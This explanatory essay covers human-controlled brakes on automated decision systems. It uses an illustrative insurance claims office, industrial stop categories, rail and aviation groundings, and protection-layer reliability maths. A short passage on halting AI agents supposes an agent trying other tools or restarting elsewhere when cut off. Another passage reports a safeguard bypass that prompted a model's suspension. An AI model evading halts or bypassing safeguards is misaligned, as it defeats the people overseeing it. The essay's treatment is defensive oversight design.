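# A human-controlled brake on automated decisions: when to use it and how it works with earlier review

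## What a brake on automated decisions is, and how it differs from review

A brake is a means for a person to halt a running automated decision process, or a defined part of it. In such a process, software settles individual cases, such as whether an insurer pays a claim or a welfare agency grants a benefit. Some of these systems follow fixed rules and others use machine learning. Many settle thousands of cases a day, most of which no person ever reads. The organisations that run them usually assign people to catch mistakes. Most of those people check decisions one at a time, but a few can stop the process.

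A brake is useful because a faulty program can repeat an error far more times than a clerk could before anyone notices. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often sent a debt notice when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), many of them processed the notices without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. One remedy would have been to check each notice more carefully. Another would have been to halt the notices, which would have required someone with the authority to do so.

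### An illustrative claims office

Take an insurance office that lets an AI system decide claims. The office is fictional and all its figures are illustrative.

| Quantity | Illustrative figure | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,200 an hour, 10 hours a day, 365 days a year | 12,000 a day, 4.38 million a year |
| Wrong decisions, normally | 1% | 12 an hour |
| Wrong decisions, during a serious fault | 15% | 180 an hour |
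| Cost of a wrong decision | €200 | €2,400 an hour normally, €36,000 during the fault |
| Cost of delay | €1 per decision per hour | |
| Capacity after a restart | 1,500 an hour | 300 an hour more than normal |
| Cases that reviewers see | 5% chosen for risk, plus a 1% random sample | 720 a day |
| Cases per reviewer | 60 a day | 12 reviewers |

Twelve reviewers may sound like a lot of checking, but 11,280 decisions a day still go out unread. A serious fault adds €33,600 an hour to the cost of errors. Even then 85 of every 100 decisions are right, so anyone who halts the whole office holds up many more sound claims than bad ones. Halting can still pay, because one wrong decision costs as much as 200 hours of delay to a single claim. (The flat €200 is crude. Wrongly refusing a claim and wrongly paying one do very different kinds of harm.)

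### Gates, overrides, appeals and cut-offs

People often describe human control in terms of whether somebody is "in the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think this phrase hides more than it explains, and look instead at the person's causal role. The person is a gate if the process needs them to produce a decision, and a switch if decisions come out anyway and the person can only step in to change or prevent them.

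An approval gate is a point where one decision waits until a person or a checking program allows it. A brake is a switch that lets decisions go ahead unless a person stops them. Baum and Laux place the dividing line between two neighbouring steps on an older scale of automation. At the first step, the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto. They argue that this changes the kind of role the human has, although on the scale it is only one more small increase in machine authority. The practical consequences support their argument, because a reviewer's absence from a gate causes a queue that somebody notices, while everything looks normal when the person responsible for the brake is absent.

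Gates need not apply to every case. Under the Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards*, a person checks a case before the decision takes effect if it meets set criteria, such as low confidence or high risk. The illustrative office treats its riskiest 5% of claims this way, but the system keeps processing the unread claims whatever the reviewers decide about the others. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) makes a similar point about standard computer security advice, which is to give a program the narrowest permissions it needs and to require human approval before consequential actions. These precautions are sensible, but they don't halt a system that is already running.

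An override is also a switch, but a person uses it to replace or cancel only a single decision. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU's rule on human oversight of high-risk AI, lists overriding an output separately from interrupting the system. An appeal comes later still, and the person hurt by the decision usually starts it. *What are the ADM safeguards?*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, covers how people can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest a decision. An appeal may reveal a fault, but it corrects only one case and doesn't help people who never appeal.

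An automatic cut-off halts the process without human action when a measured quantity crosses a limit. Machinery engineers already distinguish it from the emergency stop, which under the international standard (ISO, 2015) must start with a single human action.

The quickest way to tell these mechanisms apart is to ask what happens if everybody then goes home.

| Mechanism | What starts it | What it acts on | If nobody does anything further |
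|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | A case reaches the gate | One decision | That decision waits |
| Override | A person | One decision | All other decisions continue |
| Appeal | Usually the person affected | One decision that has taken effect | The decision stands |
| Automatic cut-off | A measured limit | The process or a part of it | Work stays halted |
| Short intervention | A person | The process, a part of it or one case | Work resumes by itself |
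| Brake | A person | The process or a part of it | Work stays halted |

### Intervention and emergency stop

The short intervention is the hardest of these to distinguish from a brake because the two look the same when used. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, defines intervention as a temporary change to what an automated system does. The system stays active in the background and resumes the work after a set time or a certain event. One of Herrmann's examples is a driver who pauses a self-parking car until a group of small children has passed.

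Herrmann argues for building such pauses into machines, using the example of the brake assistant in trucks, which is meant to prevent rear-end collisions. When a car joins the motorway close in front of a truck, the assistant may brake when the driver does not want it to. Some drivers therefore switch it off near junctions, and some then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset period, after which it switches back on automatically and signals that it has done so.

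For the truck, this is better than an off switch because the merging car causing the trouble will soon be gone. But if the illustrative office paused its faulty claims system for an hour and the system then restarted by itself, the error rate would still be 15%. So a brake should hold until somebody decides to release it. ISO's emergency stop, for example, stays engaged until a person resets it by hand, and the reset must not start the machine.

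Herrmann points out, however, that people tend to avoid an emergency stop because it can cause a costly interruption and a slow restart. They let the process run, or they invent workarounds, which are unofficial ways of getting the task done despite the machine. The chapter relies on analysis and example and doesn't measure how often this happens, and Herrmann concedes that nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface that researchers could study. The argument is still plausible. A manager in the illustrative office knows that every hour of a full stop leaves 1,200 claims waiting, and that the office can work off only 300 extra claims an hour afterwards. The manager therefore has a reason to wait one more day for evidence, but during a serious fault that ten-hour day costs an extra €336,000 at the illustrative figures. The design of the brake should therefore account from the beginning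 for the cost of restarting, because it affects whether anyone will use the brake.

### Three hard cases

A system approves a claim for a stolen bicycle, and a clerk rejects it. If the payment needed the clerk's signature, this is an approval gate. Baum and Laux would call it that even if the clerk normally signs everything without reading it. If the payment would have gone out anyway, the rejection is an override. Neither is a brake, because the next bicycle claim proceeds as before.

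Baum and Laux point out that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. A driver can be a gate for a car's lane changes, which wait for confirmation, and a switch for its choice of route, which does not. Similarly, if "the process" means the handling of this one bicycle claim, the clerk has halted all of it. For the word "brake" to be useful, the process has to mean the stream of decisions that a system produces. A workable test is whether the act holds back claims that the person has not read. The clerk's rejection does not, so it is not a brake, though ten such rejections in a morning might well persuade somebody else to use the brake.

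Suppose the office's program stops itself when the day's payments reach a total that a person chose. Baum and Laux would count that choice as "anticipatory" human control, because somebody sets bounds before the system runs and can revise them after seeing the results. They compare it to a car whose emergency braking is too fast for any driver to correct, but whose sensitivity a driver can adjust beforehand. The stop itself is still an automatic cut-off, because nobody has looked at today's claims and judged that payments should stop.

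Perez uses the word "stop" more widely, to include halts that involve no person, and argues that the safest design is sometimes a machine that halts itself and only then calls someone in. That usage is reasonable for a lawyer asking which halts the law should require. An organisation deciding whom to keep on duty needs the narrower term, because an automatic cut-off responds only to the quantity that somebody thought to measure. A spending limit, for example, would catch a fault that made the system overpay but would miss one that made it refuse valid claims, since refusals reduce payments. If a cut-off does halt the process and the person it calls in decides to keep it halted, that person is then acting as a brake.

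After a run of odd refusals, a manager halts all water-damage claims and lets the other types continue. This is a brake on a defined part of the process. The manager has not read the waiting claims, which will stay on hold until somebody releases them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a close parallel in an imagined radiology department. A radiologist who finds an error corrects the AI tool's report on one patient. The clinical lead, who sees a pattern of errors, suspends the tool for the medical conditions where it has gone wrong and reports the problem to the vendor.

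Suspending one claim type looks very like an intervention in Herrmann's scheme, but the two end differently. The scheme ranks interventions on six levels by the mental effort they demand. Rejecting a single decision sits on the lowest two. Level five, where the manager's suspension would seem to belong, includes delaying certain types of order in a warehouse until a supplier has updated some warranties. Normal work resumes there once the warranties are updated. The claims manager does not yet know what is wrong, so there is no event to wait for. If the manager had set the suspension to lapse on Monday morning, it would have been a short intervention, and probably an unwise one.

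### What "upstream" means

Upstream review is checking, by people or programs, before a decision takes effect. It can check the whole system or a single case. For example, a claim for a kitchen floor ruined by a burst pipe would go through all of these checks.

Much of the checking happens before the pipe bursts. Designers choose what information the system will use and which claims it may decide alone. Testers run it on old claims whose correct outcomes the office knows, and look for the kinds of claim it gets wrong. A manager then decides whether to put the system into use. All three can prevent an error in the kitchen claim, although none of them will see that claim.

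When the system decides to refuse a claim, a reviewer reads the claim before the letter goes out if it is among the 5% that look risky or in the 1% random sample. The EDPS notes that sampling in high-volume systems normally covers decisions that have already taken effect. The illustrative office holds its sampled cases until the reviewer has finished, so its sample counts as upstream review. For the other 94% of claims, the system sends its decision straight to the claimant.

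The EDPS considers oversight at this stage potentially the most consequential, since it is the last chance to catch an error before it does harm. It also warns organisations against using such oversight to excuse a poorly built system, because reviewers may lack the time or tools to find subtle errors. Whether a review counts as *upstream* also depends on the decision in question. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists inspecting failures afterwards as a stage of human involvement, alongside design and run time, and Baum and Laux draw the stages as a cycle in which the findings of one inspection shape the next round of design. For example, an audit in March is upstream of a claim made in April, but too late for a claimant whom the system wrongly refused in February.

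The brake is used when all of this has let a fault through. Perez therefore calls a stop a fail-safe, a mechanism for when the ordinary safeguards have failed. It can hold the kitchen claim only while the claim is still being processed. Once the refusal letter has reached the claimant, halting the system changes nothing for that household, and somebody has to find the decision and reverse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups halting and reversal under interruptibility but treats them as separate duties. Whoever controls the environment an AI agent runs in is responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, for undoing its effects.

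## What the brake halts, and the condition it leaves behind

A manager who decides to halt the illustrative claims office still has to choose how. At any moment, some claims are waiting to enter the system, others are half assessed, and a few have been decided but the decision has not been sent. Cutting the power treats all these claims alike and is often a poor way to stop a decision process.

### Three kinds of stop

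Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists the three categories of stop defined in IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The standard covers only machines, but each category has a rough counterpart in decision processing.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Counterpart for decisions | In the illustrative office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | Drop everything | The system shuts down in the middle of its claims |
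| 1 | It stops in a controlled way, then loses power | Finish the cases in hand, then halt | No new claims enter, and the system shuts down after deciding the last open one |
| 2 | It stops in a controlled way and keeps its power | Hold the output while the system stays live | The system goes on assessing claims, but no letter or payment leaves |

The equipment maker Schneider Electric explains that engineers choose among the three based on a risk assessment and what the machine has to do. When there is danger, however, the sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* allows only categories 0 and 1, and reserves category 2 for a change of operating mode. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so a robot arm could start moving again while somebody is reaching past it.

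This ranking is partly wrong for decisions. A claims system that keeps assessing claims harms nobody as long as none of its decisions are released, and staff can compare the held decisions with their own to find the fault. Holding the output is therefore often the best first stop, if the hold is outside the faulty program. For example, the office could tell its bank to refuse the program's payment orders. A hold that is only a setting inside the program has the same weakness as the robot arm that still has power.

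A robot can usually complete a movement safely because its controls still work, but a faulty claims system risks making more wrong decisions if it finishes the cases in hand. Suppose 200 claims (another illustrative figure) are half assessed when the manager orders the stop. If the system finishes them at its fault rate of 15%, it will get 30 wrong instead of the usual two, at an extra cost of €5,600. So "finishing" should normally mean saving each file at a point from which a person or a repaired system can continue.

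Dropping everything avoids those errors, but it can leave some claims in a condition that nobody planned for. Control Design, a trade magazine, notes in its account of a similar American standard that a machine must return to its initial state after a category 0 stop. The office would likewise have to start its 200 open claims again. If the system had ordered a payment but not yet recorded it, the restarted system would treat the claim as unpaid and pay it again.

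### Escalators, chemical plants and railways

Whether an abrupt stop is safe depends on what the process is holding back when it stops. Perez compares three older technologies to show this.

An escalator is the easiest to stop, because anyone can see the danger and stopping the stairs ordinarily makes riders safer. People sometimes fail to press the button, but that isn't a fault in the stop itself. A sudden halt can still throw riders off their feet, so engineers gave some escalators a "glide stop" for non-emergency use, which brings the stairs to rest within 60 inches.

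Some decision processes can be stopped all at once without harming the people they affect. If officials had halted Australia's Robodebt notices overnight, the government would have collected some debts later, and no recipient would have been worse off for not getting a notice.

A chemical plant is different because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas, which the shutdown was meant to prevent. Trained operators therefore bring the plant down in a fixed order, backed up by an automatic shutdown system, relief valves and physical containment. Engineers commonly design the automatic system so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards its safe state. Under American law, a court that halts a workplace because of imminent danger may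 not shut out the people needed to stop the work safely.

The double payment is a small version of the same problem. To avoid it, the office has to let each payment order and its record go through together, or cancel both, before it shuts anything down. Somebody has to work out the shutdown sequence in advance, since a manager dealing with a fault is unlikely to get it right.

A train that stops on an open line obstructs the one behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, which Perez consulted, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, or to the nearest signal box, and clip small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. The driver had to treat the absence of a further signal as a danger signal.

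That rule about silence is worth copying. Suppose the claims office has agreed that a repair firm may begin work if the office doesn't object within two days. When the claims system halts, it stops sending objections, so the firm goes on making repairs that nobody has approved. The office needs to tell the firm about the stop, and it would be safer still for the agreement to treat silence as a refusal. The office also needs to check how every other organisation that receives the system's decisions would treat its silence.

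Where a train stops also matters. On current trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform and let people out there. This is sensible, but passengers may not know it. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when a carriage filled with smoke. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. Investigators found that the lack of any visible response had spread the fear. Claimants who hear nothing during a stop may file the same claim again or pay for repairs they cannot afford. A short message saying that the office has their claim and has paused decisions would prevent some of that.

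### Lac-Mégantic

A process can still be dangerous after it has been stopped. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train by themselves, so it stayed in place only while a running locomotive kept up the pressure in its air brakes.

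Later that night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure then leaked away, and shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

Perez emphasises that the regulators then wrote rules about securing a train that has already halted and left the decision to halt unchanged. Transport Canada ordered railways to keep unauthorised people out of the cabs of unattended locomotives. It also forbade railways to leave a locomotive coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on a main track.

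The firefighters were doing their ordinary job and had good reason to switch off the engine, but the train's safety depended on it. Software can fail in the same way. If a technician who has not heard about the stop restarts a server for routine maintenance, the claims program may start up with it and begin sending letters. Before relying on a halted state, an organisation should therefore ask whether the system would stay halted overnight if everybody else did their usual work.

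### A safe state when people are waiting

A safe state is the condition in which a halted process does least harm. The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to halt a high-risk system in such a state, but Perez points out that the Act neither defines the term nor explains how to reach one. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found no other that fills the gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

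For a robot arm, the safe state is usually to stand still. The equivalent for a decision process would be to issue no decisions while the system is halted. This works badly when people depend on its decisions, though it is tempting because it is simple and nobody can blame a halted system for a new mistake.

If a welfare agency halts the system that recalculates everybody's benefit each month, "do nothing" could mean that no money goes out, or that last month's amounts go out unchanged. Paying nothing would leave families unable to buy food because of a fault that may have affected only a few of them. Repeating last month's amounts is much better for existing recipients, but it does not help somebody who applied last week and has no earlier amount to repeat. That person needs a provisional payment or a clerk who can decide the case by hand.

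Wages are similar. If a payroll system begins to miscalculate overtime and the employer holds all wages until the fault is fixed, people may miss their rent. Repeating last month's pay will cause mostly small errors, which the employer can correct later. New employees again need separate treatment, and so do people who have just left, who would otherwise receive a wage they have not earned.

Treatment is the hardest case because there is no earlier amount to repeat. If a hospital halts the system that ranks its referrals, every patient waits, and the delay most harms those the system should have put first. Seeing patients in order of arrival would keep the clinic busy, but it would put a patient with a suspected tumour behind many people with minor complaints. The hospital needs staff who can pick out at least the urgent cases without the system.

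"Do nothing" is therefore safe for decisions that take something away and can wait, such as a demand for repayment, but unsafe for decisions that give people something they need. An organisation can use this difference by holding refusals and letting approvals through. In the claims office, that would protect claimants from a system that wrongly refuses them, but if the system pays too much, the overpayments would continue.

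Perez proposes a legal duty for institutions such as hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service when an AI system is interrupted. Each sector would have its own required level, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply, but short of normal service. According to Perez, no existing law on business continuity or AI imposes this duty. The proposal seems right, but using human staff to meet it would be expensive. If the illustrative office's reviewers dropped all their other work, they could decide only 6% of the day's claims.

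That might be enough if the most urgent 6% of claims reached them. A household with no heating would go first and a scratched car bumper could wait, even though the illustrative delay cost is €1 an hour for both. Somebody would need to mark the urgent claims as they arrive, using a method that still works when the system is down. The alternative is to return to an earlier version of the software, one of the measures in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026. This would restore far more capacity, but it would only help if the newer version introduced the fault.

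### What has to be closed

Once the office has chosen its safe state, it has to get there. Stopping the main program leaves several other things open.

1. **New cases.** Staff close the entrance to the system but keep the one for claimants open. Claims still arrive, get a date and wait in a queue.
2. **Cases in progress.** The system saves each file with a note of how far it got, so that nobody later mistakes a half-finished assessment for a decision.
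3. **Scheduled tasks.** These include the overnight payment run, the reminder letters and any rule that closes a claim when the claimant misses a deadline. Staff should suspend the deadlines too, or the office will reject people for failing to answer while it was itself unable to reply.
4. **Instructions already sent.** Payment orders may be at the bank and letters at the printer. Somebody has to contact each recipient and cancel what can still be cancelled.
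5. **Permissions.** The passwords and digital keys that let the system pay, write or change records remain valid until somebody withdraws them.

Permissions matter most when the system is an AI agent, which carries out tasks by operating other software. Perez explains that the agent's AI model only produces a request, such as to send an email, and an ordinary program with access to the email account carries it out. People can halt that program by conventional means, such as revoking its password or cutting its connection, even if the model keeps producing requests.

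People may have to halt an agent in several places. Perez counts at least six, including the model, its connections to other tools, the servers and the electricity supply. A halt at any one of them is incomplete. If staff cut off one tool, the agent may try another, and if they shut down its server, somebody or something may start it again elsewhere. Cutting the electricity doesn't recall messages the agent has already sent, and it may destroy the logs that investigators need. Wherever people halt the agent, they must use controls that it cannot change.

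The order of these steps matters, as it does in the chemical plant. If the claims office withdrew every permission first, the system could no longer record where it had stopped. The office would do better to withdraw the permissions to pay and send letters immediately, and the permission to write to the log only once the files are safe. It should then move the logs somewhere the system cannot reach. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve operating data and the model when the government orders a stop.

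### Actions that nobody can undo

Critics could fairly object that the brake comes too late for decisions that have already taken effect. Rollback, which returns software to an earlier state, can restore an office's own records, but it can't undo the effect of a letter someone has already read. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent sells a customer's investments faster than the customer can read the confirmations. Stopping the agent prevents further sales but doesn't recover the investments already sold, and reversing those sales is slow, costly and incomplete. Perez adds that many agents in use lack even the rollback that would contain simpler failures.

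Agents can act over long sequences while people check on them only occasionally. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this kind of oversight leaves regulators badly equipped to intervene. An agent may finish several irreversible actions between checks.

The objection is correct about the actions already taken, but stopping can still prevent further harm. If the claims office halts its system three hours into a serious fault, it prevents the wrong decisions the system would have made in the fourth hour. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *PJS v. News Group Newspapers*, where it kept an injunction in place although the private information had already appeared abroad and online, because further publication could cause further distress.

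Many actions also become irreversible only after some time, and an organisation can lengthen that time. Perez suggests holding transfers before they settle, keeping deleted files recoverable and delaying messages before they are sent. Perez would do this only where the possible harm justifies the delay, and would make exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

The illustrative figures support that restriction. If the office held every decision for two hours, a stop could recall the last 2,400. During a serious fault, about 336 of these would be errors that a sound system would not have made, so the hold would save €67,200. But delaying 12,000 decisions a day by two hours each would cost €24,000 a day. The hold would pay for itself only if a serious fault occurred about every three days, and an office with faults that frequent should not be using the system. Holding only the decisions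 that are hard to reverse, such as very large payments, would cost far less.

The objection is strongest when a single action does all the harm, and such an action needs an approval gate. If an agent can sell an entire portfolio in a minute, no person will stop it in time, and a short holding period may not help if nobody checks the sale during that time.

### Stopping some cases without stopping all

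The scope of a stop depends on what the organisation can separate. A US government action in June 2026 demonstrated this with two AI models from the American company Anthropic. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

On 12 June, three days after Fable's release, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the demonstration of this bypass had found only minor, previously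 known software weaknesses, which other public models could also find.

The order did not mention American users, but they lost access too. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company therefore suspended both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

This was a product withdrawal, but the same problem can arise in something as small as a claims office. To halt only water-damage claims, a manager needs something to identify them before the system decides them. If the faulty system also sorts claims by type, the manager has to trust its sorting or stop everything. The office can avoid this by asking claimants to choose a type on the form, but it has to do so before the fault occurs.

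Even when a narrow stop is possible, it may not cover enough. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A district court blocked the order, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", and criticised officials for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government then issued a second order with the same effect. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

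In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in American service within days of the model's second crash, before investigators had established the cause. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their "soonest planned landing", much as a category 1 stop lets a machine finish its movement.

The two cases differ in how much the halted things had in common. Oil rigs have different equipment and crews, so one rig's failure is limited evidence about the others. Every 737 MAX had the same flight-control software, which turned out to be part of the problem. An AI system that decides all of an office's claims is more like the aircraft. A manager who halts only the water-damage claims should therefore have reviewers check a sample of fire and theft decisions the same day, in case the fault is there but harder to see.

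### Conditions for restarting

The FAA set no date for the 737 MAX to return. It lifted the grounding in November 2020, after specifying the corrections that each aircraft needed "before further flight". The fault lay in how the flight-control software interacted with a sensor and the pilots, and in how regulators had certified the aircraft, so the return required a software change, new training and a fresh certification rather than just a new part. The FAA had treated the Boeing 787 similarly in 2013, when it let the aircraft fly again once operators had modified the battery system. In both cases the regulator wanted proof that the danger was gone, and Perez notes that neither return depended on finishing the accident investigation.

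Access to Fable and Mythos also returned on the basis of evidence, although no law had set out the steps. Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the demonstrated bypass. According to Perez, the government validated this remedy before access returned in stages. The export controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Android Authority reported that Mythos returned only for trusted partners. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as still being restored.

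People under pressure to resume tend to skip such steps. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, warns that workers who feel rushed can neglect parts of a startup procedure. It also describes a worker who cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to resume before anyone had checked whether it was safe to move, and the robot struck the worker.

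The claims office could make the same mistake by restarting as soon as the error rate fell back to 1%. The rate might have fallen only because a storm had passed and the difficult claims had stopped arriving. It would be better to wait until staff have found and fixed the fault and the repaired system has decided the held claims correctly, with its decisions still on hold. The office could then release one type of claim, have reviewers read a larger sample than usual, and add the other types over several days. Clearing the backlog would require the system to work faster than usual, so it would be wise to test it at that speed before relying on it.

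Another danger is that nobody gets round to restarting the automated decisions. Perez would let a public agency's emergency orders expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that they were necessary. That makes sense for a government that halts somebody else's business, since it bears little of the loss. An office's own brake has to hold until somebody releases it, so it should not expire this way. The office can instead set a date by which the manager must either release the brake or record why it should stay on.

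## Why a well-placed brake should rarely be needed

Recovering from a full stop is slow, so the claims office would like to need one rarely. There is also an argument that a frequent need for the brake is a warning about the rest of the system:

1. A stop is costly, comes late and depends on a person.
2. Earlier checks can catch most faults at a lower cost.
3. If an organisation often needs its brake anyway, its earlier checks are probably failing.

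Besides creating a backlog, a stop comes after the fault has already cost the office money. If the manager takes three hours to recognise a serious fault, the system will have made 504 more wrong decisions than a sound system would have, at an extra cost of €100,800. Testers who find the same fault before release prevent all 504.

The manager may also fail to act at all. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant typically fails to take the correct action about one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the failure rate may fall to one in a hundred. These are planning figures for people who have clear alarms and written instructions for responding to them. A claims manager has more time than a plant operator but usually vaguer evidence, so one in ten seems a reasonable guess for the manager too.

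Michael Santoro, in an essay for the Modern War Institute, goes further and calls late human override the least trustworthy way to correct a military AI system. Santoro argues that if a situation is too unusual for a model trained on extensive data, one stressed operator is unlikely to judge it better. This is a fair point about replacing a single decision, but using a brake requires less knowledge. The claims manager doesn't have to know the right answer to any claim, only that the system is getting too many wrong. Santoro still wants people to watch for signs that the whole system is failing, while designers exercise most of the control beforehand.

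The second premise is standard advice in process safety, the branch of engineering that deals with refineries and chemical plants. The field's international standard, IEC 61511, whose 2003 edition is reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), recommends making the process itself safe where possible and adding protective systems for the risk that remains. Earlier checks also have drawbacks, because they delay releases and each extra round of testing tends to find less than the one before. At some point it makes more sense to accept that a few faults will get through, and the office has a brake for that reason.

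Process Online's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* describes a plant that fits the conclusion. The plant's safety system had shut down a heater five times in five years because too little fuel gas was reaching it. Staff had tested the safety devices regularly, and the design had not changed since installation. The maintenance supervisor explained that budget cuts had reduced maintenance of a gas filter from once a quarter to once a year, and dirty gas was clogging it. The last-resort device was working properly, and it was needed so often because of the clogged filter.

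### Layers of protection

IEC 61511 defines a protection layer as any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation. Examples in a plant include the ordinary control system, an alarm that an operator answers, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve. According to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, a valid layer must be specific, auditable, independent and dependable. In the claims office, a general instruction to "watch for problems" would fail at least the first two requirements, because it names no particular fault and nobody could check whether it works.

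Engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to decide whether a plant has enough layers. They estimate how often something starts to go wrong, multiply that by the chance that each layer fails, and compare the result with the accident rate they are willing to accept. The two quantities that matter most for the final layer are the demand rate, which is how often a fault gets past everything earlier, and the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the final layer then doesn't work. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) multiply the two in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* to get the rate of accidents that the layer fails to prevent.

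Suppose the illustrative office has 20 faults a year, each of which would become serious if nobody caught it. Testing before release catches 80%, which leaves four. Automatic limits on the live output, such as a cut-off that fires when refusals rise too far, catch 75% of those. One fault a year therefore reaches the brake:

20 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 1 demand a year

If the brake works nine times in ten, the office averages one unstopped fault every ten years. If faults arrive at random, the chance of at least one unstopped fault is about 10% in the first year and 63% within ten years.

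Without the two earlier layers, the office would need its brake 20 times a year and would halt about every two and a half weeks. To limit unstopped faults to one in ten years, the brake would have to work 199 times in 200, which is better than the HSE's figure for an operator under the best conditions. A brake that depends on a person can protect the office only if other checks have already removed most of the faults.

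Lundteigen and colleagues show the same effect in a plant's flare system, which burns off excess gas. The engineers want a valve to open reliably enough to keep accidents below one in 10,000 years. At two demands a year, the valve can fail at most once in 200 demands and needs about four tests a year. At 20 demands a year, it can fail at most once in 2,000 and needs about 36 tests a year, which Lundteigen and colleagues consider unrealistic, partly because the tests wear out the equipment. The failure rates are hypothetical, but the relation holds for any device of this kind.

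Stopping even nine faults in ten is modest by the standards of process safety. The lowest of IEC 61511's four reliability grades requires a device to fail on fewer than one demand in ten, so the office's brake would just miss it. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows an ordinary alarm with a human response to reduce risk by a factor of up to ten. The office may find it easier to reduce unstopped faults by improving the tests than by improving the manager's response. Raising the share of faults that testing catches from 80% to 90% would halve the demands on the brake.

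### When one cause defeats both checks

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the testers draw their practice claims from the office's archive, and a colleague uses the same archive to set the limits for a normal refusal rate. If a new type of claim is missing from the archive, the testers won't try it and the colleague won't account for it in the limits. A fault in handling those claims may then pass both checks for the same reason.

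If 10% of faults get past both checks in this way, two faults a year go straight to the brake. The original catch rates still apply to the other 18.

| Illustrative figures, per year | Checks fail independently | 10% of faults defeat both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 20 | 20 |
| Faults that pass both checks through a shared cause | 0 | 2 |
| Other faults left after testing | 4 | 3.6 |
| Other faults left after automatic limits | 1 | 0.9 |
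| Demands on the brake | 1 | 2.9 |
| Unstopped faults | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| Average time between unstopped faults | 10 years | About 3.4 years |

A shared cause that affects only one fault in ten nearly triples the demands on the brake. Even if testing caught all of the other 18 faults, the two with the shared cause would still get through, so the office would gain more by having somebody write test claims that are not in the archive.

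The 10% is an assumption, but data from the oil and gas industry suggest that people underestimate this problem. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and estimated that 11% to 20% of component failures come from a shared cause, depending on the type of equipment. An earlier handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. The study compared similar components, such as valves of the same type. The office has two different kinds of check, so shared causes should be rarer there, but using one archive for both purposes loses some of that advantage.

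A high demand rate doesn't by itself prove that the checks share a cause of failure. The office would also get 2.9 demands a year if its checks were independent but 58 faults arrived instead of 20, perhaps because it had begun to update the software every week. It can distinguish the two cases by counting the faults its testers catch, which would be about 46 a year with 58 faults and independent checks, but about 14 with 20 faults and a shared cause. The office therefore needs to record what each layer catches as well as how often it uses the brake. IEC 61511 requires plants to compare the actual demand rate with the rate their designers assumed, and to monitor what caused each demand.

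The brake can fail from the same cause that produced the fault. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text describes how control equipment can fail and create a danger while similar equipment in the protective system fails for the same reason. If the claims manager relies on an error report that the claims system produces, a fault in that system may make wrong decisions look right in the report. If the two shared-cause faults also escaped the manager this way, the office would have 2.09 unstopped faults a year instead of 0.29, or about one every six months, even though the brake would still stop nine in ten of the other faults.

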